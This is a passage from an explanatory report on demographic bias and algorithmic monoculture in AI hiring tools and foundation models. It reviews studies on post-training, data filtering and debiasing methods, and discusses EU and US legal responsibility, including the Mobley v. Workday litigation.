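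Post-training lowered older candidates' chance of a callback by an average of 3.6 percentage points. It disadvantaged them in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 had no age gap as a base model but a ten-point gap after post-training. The researchers checked saved versions of Olmo 3 and traced the increase in its age gap to instruction tuning, which also brought the largest improvement in choosing candidates whose skills and experience matched the job.

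These two changes may be connected. The match between candidates' qualifications and the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training, so the post-trained models relied more on the profiles. They may have started using the graduation date along with the other details. In that case, post-training could have exposed a bias the models had already learned from web text, as Itzhak and colleagues found with some cognitive biases. Bone and colleagues identified the stage at which the gap appeared, but not the data it came from.

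The results for race give only limited support to Gao and colleagues' hypothesis. As base models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 disadvantaged Black candidates by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training almost eliminated both gaps. Across the other models, post-training had almost no average effect on the racial gap.

### Decisions about real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied real decisions, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and then recommended some of them. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants it did not recommend.

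Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate is 90% of the white rate, which is above the 80% threshold that American regulators use as a warning sign. But an average over 1,746 positions can hide large gaps in individual jobs. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found that 10.62% had a ratio below the threshold for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and about 15% of applications.

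If everyone who applied to the positions with such gaps had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. The true numbers may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

None of this inequality came from web text. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The games did not ask about race, and the company tried to remove bias from every model. The study is therefore strong evidence that hiring algorithms can produce unequal outcomes, but not of how often language models do so.

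### X-rays, dialect and speech

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared a foundation model for chest X-rays with an ordinary baseline model, using 127,118 X-rays taken from 42,884 patients between 2002 and 2017. The study first tested whether the numbers each model used to represent an X-ray differed by the patient's sex or race. Ten of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in the foundation model, compared with four in the baseline.

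The foundation model also served some groups less well. Its performance at recognising normal X-rays was 6.8–7.8% below average for women, and its performance at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 10.7–11.6% below average for Black patients. The researchers used old images, so the errors did not affect anyone's treatment. The two models differ in more than their pretraining data, so it is hard to say what caused the gaps. Salmani and Lewis isolated pretraining better in their study of Alzheimer's disease, and they too found larger gaps in the pretrained model.

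Language models can also treat people differently because of how they write. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and others, in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Attempts to make the models fairer hid this bias without removing it. A résumé audit that changes only the name would not detect this bias, because every version uses the same standard English. The 2024 study tested models' judgements about writers, not decisions by real employers.

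The speech recognition errors listed in the 2021 Stanford report harm users more directly, since a poor transcript makes the product worse for them. In 2020, Koenecke and others tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the part of each system that processes sound. This suggests that the cause is a shortage of suitable recordings rather than stereotypes in web text.

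### How a shared model changes the harm

Auditing a model in isolation can't measure the effect of many employers using it. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model and the same criteria, the chance is 20%. The average qualified applicant receives two wrongful rejections in both cases, but with a shared model a fifth of them receive ten and the rest receive none.

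Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure for cases between these extremes:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

In an invented example, two employers' systems each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, and both wrongly reject the same 12%. If the errors were independent, this overlap would be 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the homogenisation is 12% ÷ 4%, or 3. A value of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than they would by chance.

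Researchers call the widespread use of one algorithm a monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that a monoculture can make employers' decisions worse on average, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. When employers compete for the same candidates, judging them independently gives employers a better chance of spotting people whom a single algorithm would miss.

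Creel and Hellman (2022) argued that shutting people out of a whole field of opportunity is a problem even if those people do not share a race or sex. This goes beyond most definitions of bias, which compare groups. A model could reject equal shares of men and women and still reject the same individuals everywhere it is used.

### How often models reject the same people

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found that commercial systems in several fields tended to fail the same people, and that this mostly continued as the systems improved. One possible explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone. The researchers tested this with skin images and found that dermatologists' errors only partly predicted which images all the models would get wrong.

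*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated employers that use language models to screen résumés. Twenty models from five companies rated 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In the simulation, employers filling the same job each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer. That figure would be about 0.3% if 20 employers chose independently at random, and 75% if they all used the same model, since every employer would pick the same quarter.

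Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but far less than independent decisions would have. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors. So did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that decisions could become more alike as models improve. Some applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case agreement among the models was correct.

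Bone and colleagues measured the share of candidates that at least nine of their ten models rejected in favor of the other candidate. Post-training raised this share from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, and a smaller part from shared demographic bias.

The real pymetrics data shows the same tendency. Among people who applied to ten positions, the company's models rejected 4% for all ten, and among those who applied to four, they rejected 10% for all four. The table compares the results with a rough estimate of what independent decisions would produce, based on the average rejection rate in each study.

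| Test | Independent decisions | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, all of 20 employers | 0.3% | about 20% |
| Bone and colleagues, nine of ten base models | 1% | 5.6% |
| Bone and colleagues, nine of ten post-trained models | 1% | 17.3% |
| *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, all of four positions | 3% | 10% |
| *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, all of ten positions | 0.02% | 4% |

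Human employers do not necessarily show this pattern. The pymetrics researchers reanalysed a field experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Similar applications failed everywhere almost exactly as often as they would if each company decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and some of the companies may have used algorithms themselves.

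### Whether more people end up without a job

Measuring exclusion from interviews may overstate the effect on employment. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill. Suppose 11 candidates apply to 10 employers with one vacancy each. If all the employers use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on until one person is left without a job. If every employer uses a different ranking, one person is still left without a job. The choice of algorithm affects who goes without a job, but not how many people do.

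The earlier example of ten employers works differently because each employer rejects a fixed share of applicants and never lowers its standards to fill its last vacancy. This is a fairly good description of the first round of screening but a poor one of the whole labour market.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to exclude an entire race or sex. If every available algorithm ranked one group or another at the bottom, a shared one would be certain to exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm did this, a shared one could never exclude a whole group, but a mixture could by chance. They add that a shared algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect and correct, since there is only one ranking to inspect.

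Kim and colleagues tested some of these market effects in a simulation with 60 applicants and 30 employers that each had one job. When all the employers used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because the most successful ones had several offers to choose from. But employers were less likely to hire the candidates human raters considered best. Sending more applications also helped less. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find work when decisions were random, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model.

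Two hiring systems that leave the same number of people unemployed can also differ in how long each person stays unemployed. If every employer has its own preferences, somebody who is rejected this year may well be hired next year, but if employers share a stable algorithm, it could rank the same person last each time. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about the number of jobs does not rule this out, and the simulations do not follow applicants over time.

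The evidence on differences between groups is also mixed. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training increased inequality in exclusion rates. Rates for different groups ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% among base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% among post-trained models, so the gap between the highest and lowest grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. But relative inequality fell, because the highest rate went from nearly three times the lowest to less than twice. Age made the largest difference after post-training, with an average rate of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

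### Whether adaptation restores variety

Employers rarely use a foundation model in exactly the same way. They write different prompts, advertise different jobs and may fine-tune the model on their own past decisions. These differences could make one employer's errors more independent of another's, and several results suggest they do to some extent. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which the acceptance rate varied across 820 versions of a hiring prompt. In their own tests, changing the role from recruiter to senior expert widened the salary gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

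However, the pattern of bias can stay the same when the prompt changes. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the same occupations usually remained the most biased after prompting, even when the average bias fell. Two employers using different prompts could reject different numbers of people but still reject the same people first.

*Picking on the Same Person* directly tests the effect of fine-tuning. Bommasani and colleagues used RoBERTa to build classifiers for four text tasks, including judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. They either trained only a new final layer or fine-tuned the whole model. The classifiers with only a new final layer, which shared all of RoBERTa's original weights, failed the same groups more consistently than the fully fine-tuned ones. This supports the idea that fine-tuning restores some variety in which groups the classifiers fail.

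But the number of weights that models shared did not reliably predict how similar their failures would be. A fine-tuning method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much variety as full fine-tuning. On pictures of celebrities, classifiers built on CLIP had less similar failures than classifiers trained from scratch on the same pictures. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspected that CLIP's broader pretraining had kept its classifiers from picking up the quirks of the small dataset.

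In separate experiments with census and credit data, models trained on the same examples usually failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different examples from the same source. Both kinds of models had nearly the same overall accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. The researchers also found little sign of the effect when they looked at racial groups instead of individuals.

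None of these tests gave ten employers the same language model and let each fine-tune it on its own hiring records. The pymetrics data is the closest real comparison. The company trained models on examples from its clients' own staff, but it often used the same model for several positions and reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Customising the models provided some variety. When the company ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. But people apply to far fewer jobs than that. The researchers estimated that applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

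## Where to intervene and who is responsible

Each account of where bias comes from suggests a different remedy. If web data is the main cause, developers should filter it before pretraining. If the pretrained model determines how biased the models built from it are, someone could repair it once for everybody. If fine-tuning data matters most, each vendor has to correct its own examples. If training and compression add bias, engineers have to change those procedures. These remedies differ in how well they work, what they cost and who can use them.

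### How filters choose web text

Developers filter web text with blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. Quality classifiers favour pages that resemble a set of good examples. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other methods. In one, developers discard text that a small language model predicts poorly, which favours writing similar to the model's training data. In the other, a large model rates each page against a written definition of quality.

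Some of the clearest evidence that filters can remove minority writing comes from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which was filtered with a blocklist of about 400 words. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined 100,000 of the pages the list removed. Only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual pages, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

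They also labelled each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. But African American English made up only 0.07% of the pages that remained. Based on the removal rates, its share would have been only about 0.11% without the blocklist. Most of the shortage therefore came from what the crawl collected, other filters or how well the model recognised the dialect.

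Quality classifiers also favour some writers. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3. It learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit from random Common Crawl pages, using the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …)</sup>)

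Each *x* is how often a word or short phrase appears, *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. Words typical of the good examples raise the score, and words typical of the rest of the web lower it.

The researchers used the filter to score articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The scores did not match ratings of news outlets' accuracy or success in literary awards. The researchers did not train a language model on the filtered articles, so they showed whose writing the filter scores higher but not how that affects a model.

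Newer filters use different examples of good text but can have similar problems. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers help by discarding poor pages, not because the pages they keep resemble the good examples. These classifiers can also respond to irrelevant features, such as length. For image-text data, *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that keeping only English captions improved results on Western-centred tests but made models perform worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

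*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

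The paper concludes that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often, but one of them, a list of slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people. The percentages also leave out every sentence that no filter flagged, so a developer can't use them to work out how much text about each group would be lost.

Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. One flagged sentence described how doctors examine warts. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often filters make mistakes.

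Filtering can still be useful. Trhlik and colleagues lowered a small model's stereotype scores by removing toxic sentences, although Yahia and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing less biased data.

### Whether to leave toxic text in

Removing toxic text from training data could make a model harder to correct later. Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts made base models more toxic, and they also tried to detoxify those models.

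Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its internal numbers. It has more concepts than independent directions, so some concepts have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*<sub>*i*</sub> = max |*v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>|, for all *j* ≠ *i*

The directions *v* have length 1, so their overlap ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If a model was trained on little toxic text, its direction for toxicity might overlap with, for example, its direction for medical vocabulary. Pushing the model away from toxicity could then make it write worse about medicine.

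The researchers tested this with steering, which shifts some of the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. They also tested an instruction to be respectful and two kinds of post-training. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100.

| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Gehman and colleagues' prompts, no 4chan | Gehman and colleagues' prompts, 10% 4chan |
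|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

With every method, the model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic than the one trained without it. The advantage was generally largest when 4chan supplied about 10% of the data. Weak steering barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering reduced it, and the reduction was larger in the model trained on 4chan data.

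Li and colleagues go too far in calling this a definitive answer to the question of filtering. They tested only models with one billion parameters, and they measured toxicity, not stereotypes. Given Trhlik and colleagues' result, keeping toxic text might make a model easier to detoxify but more prone to stereotypes. A developer who publishes the base model also can't ensure that others will detoxify it.

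### Repairing the model once

Another option is to correct the pretrained model before others adapt it. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa. They first fine-tuned it on one task with a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim":

loss = classification loss + *α* × (sum of *φ*(*w*)² over the group words in the text)

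Here *φ*(*w*) is the change in the model's prediction when the word *w* is missing, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. They then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the model on another dataset without the penalty.

The table shows results for detecting hate speech on the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Models with one round of fine-tuning trained only on the final dataset, while those with two rounds trained on the other site's posts first. Each figure is the sum of the absolute differences between the false positive rate for each group word and the overall rate, so a lower figure means a fairer model.

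| Final dataset | One round, no penalty | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, penalty in the first | One round with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Debiasing the model beforehand reduced the disparity by about 40%, but an extra round of training without any penalty achieved most of that reduction. Applying the penalty during training on the final task reduced the disparity much more, but it also lowered the Gab classifier's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.43. Debiasing beforehand did not lower the score.

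Debiasing a model before fine-tuning worked better than debiasing it during training on the final task at preventing harmless posts in African American English from being flagged. But it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on a test of gender bias in matching pronouns to people. Removing three kinds of bias at once was unstable, and one version failed in five of six runs on the pronoun task.

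### Editing individual neurons

Newer methods alter a few of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network, without retraining it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, first found words, such as "nurturing" and "cheerleader", that made a model especially confident about a person's gender. They then estimated how much each neuron feeding the final layer contributed to that confidence:

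contribution = *h* × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂(1/*H*)/∂*h*] d*α*

*H* is the entropy of the model's guess, which is low when the guess is confident, and *h* is the neuron's normal value. The integral averages the neuron's effect as *α* raises its value from zero to normal. The researchers fixed the neurons with the highest contributions at a constant value, so those neurons no longer responded to the text. In a second version of the method, the researchers started with the group and looked for neurons that changed which words the model associated with it.

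The second version raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions from 54.5% to 74.5%, while accuracy on questions that contained the answer fell from 91.2% to 89.0%. A fairness instruction in the prompt produced a similar gain on ambiguous questions but lowered accuracy on the others by about five points. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, editing neurons raised accuracy on ambiguous questions by nine points and lowered it on the others by nearly five. Much of the bias remained, as Llama 3.1's gender score on StereoSet fell only from 77.3 to 69.8, where 50 is ideal.

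In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) searched BERT for the neurons behind individual stereotypes and found an average of one to three for each. Switching them off made the stereotyped sentences harder for the model to predict. The paper describes this effect as selective, but in one version of BERT, predictions worsened almost as much for the comparison sentences. Those sentences contained other stereotypes, so the test doesn't show how switching off the neurons affected predictions of ordinary language.

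The researchers also tested the edited models on software engineering tasks. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of comments fell by 46 percentage points in a model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, but did not change in one that had. The fine-tuned result matters more in practice because a developer would normally fine-tune BERT before using it this way.

### What each option costs and who can use it

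| Place to act | Who can act | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The model's developer | Repeating pretraining | Reduced bias in small models, but results depend on the data |
| Pretrained model | Anyone with the weights | Some computing time and possible loss of accuracy | Partial reductions, mostly on benchmarks |
| Fine-tuning data | The application's developer | Finding or editing examples | Can offset an old bias if the examples contradict it |
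| Prompt | The application's developer or user | Very little | Inconsistent across models |
| Compression | Whoever compresses the model | Writing suitable sentence pairs | Fair-GPTQ helped most of the models tested, with some loss of ability |

The interventions differ greatly in the resources they need. The larger Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million, while Voria and colleagues ran their entire study in about 26 hours of processor time, though on much smaller models. A vendor can't repeat the pretraining of a model it only licenses, and it can't edit neurons if the model's owner keeps the weights private. But it can usually change its own examples and test the finished tool. The model's developer can reach far more products with one change, but it can't foresee every use or check how the change affects each one.

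### Who answers for the harm

Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that responsibility is split between the provider of a foundation model and the developer of an application, and that people had no established way to complain. For example, an employer can blame the vendor of a hiring tool, the vendor can blame the model's developer, and the developer can reply that it never designed the model for hiring.

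The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the provider of the finished system, such as the hiring tool vendor. It treats tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to find bias, which helps with the lack of group labels that Hooker described.

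These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The amendment has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the meantime, employers are still subject to older EU laws against discrimination at work.

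The Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include most foundation models, have applied since August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of their training content and tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. They must also keep technical documentation that covers, where applicable, how they detect biases in the data. Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the public summary. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

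For most models, these duties require developers to disclose information, not to remove bias. Only developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A vendor could therefore receive all the information the law requires and still be unable to examine the web data itself.

American applicants rely mainly on older discrimination laws. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in federal court in California in 2023. The plaintiffs say Workday's screening software disadvantaged applicants because of their race, sex, age or disability. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, so applicants may be able to sue a vendor directly.

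In 2026, Lin issued several more rulings that let the case continue. HR Dive reported that she held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, and *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing) dates that order to March 6. On June 22, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). That reasoning can cover applicants outside California, according to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026). In July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

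The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up that group and reject the other proposed groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also said that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chose its own settings. Applicants may have to sue separately if that customisation makes their experiences too different.

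*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the date of the Workday hearing as March 9, 2027, and Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, also places it that month. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminated. It may be able to find that they did without establishing whether the bias came from web data, fine-tuning or a customer's settings, because a claim can rest on the tools' unequal effect on applicants.

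Some states and cities have their own rules. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

### Whose standard of fairness

Critics object that "debiasing" a model imposes one contested idea of fairness on everyone who uses it. Lin and colleagues, for example, define a model as free of stereotypes if it gives every group about the same probability after a word such as "doctor". Someone who thinks a model should reflect the actual workforce would consider equal probabilities a distortion.

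Reasonable standards can also conflict in hiring. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from group A are qualified, and 40 of 100 from group B. A tool that makes no mistakes recommends 60 people from A and 40 from B. Its error rate is zero for both groups, but B's recommendation rate is 67% of A's, below American regulators' 80% threshold. Recommending 50 people from each group would equalise the recommendation rates, but the tool would have to reject ten qualified people from A and recommend ten unqualified people from B. American law also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race or sex.

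One reply is that no neutral alternative exists. Gururangan and colleagues argue that anyone who builds a dataset has to decide which language to include, so no dataset suits every purpose. Leaving the web's proportions alone favours the people who publish most. This is a good answer to the claim that doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't establish which standard a developer should adopt.

Careful reviewers can also disagree about the same kind of text. The students who reviewed sentences for Stranisci and colleagues marked 41 for removal because the sentences presented sex workers as commodities, and 22 to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible. The researchers recommend consulting the affected groups, although members of a group may also disagree.

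People can agree on a standard for one application more easily than for a foundation model. Few would defend a hiring tool that rejects someone because of their name, even if they disagree about how a model should portray the gender of doctors. A standard built into a foundation model also affects applications it doesn't suit. For example, a program that helps historians identify people in 19th-century records needs to reflect that most doctors then were men.
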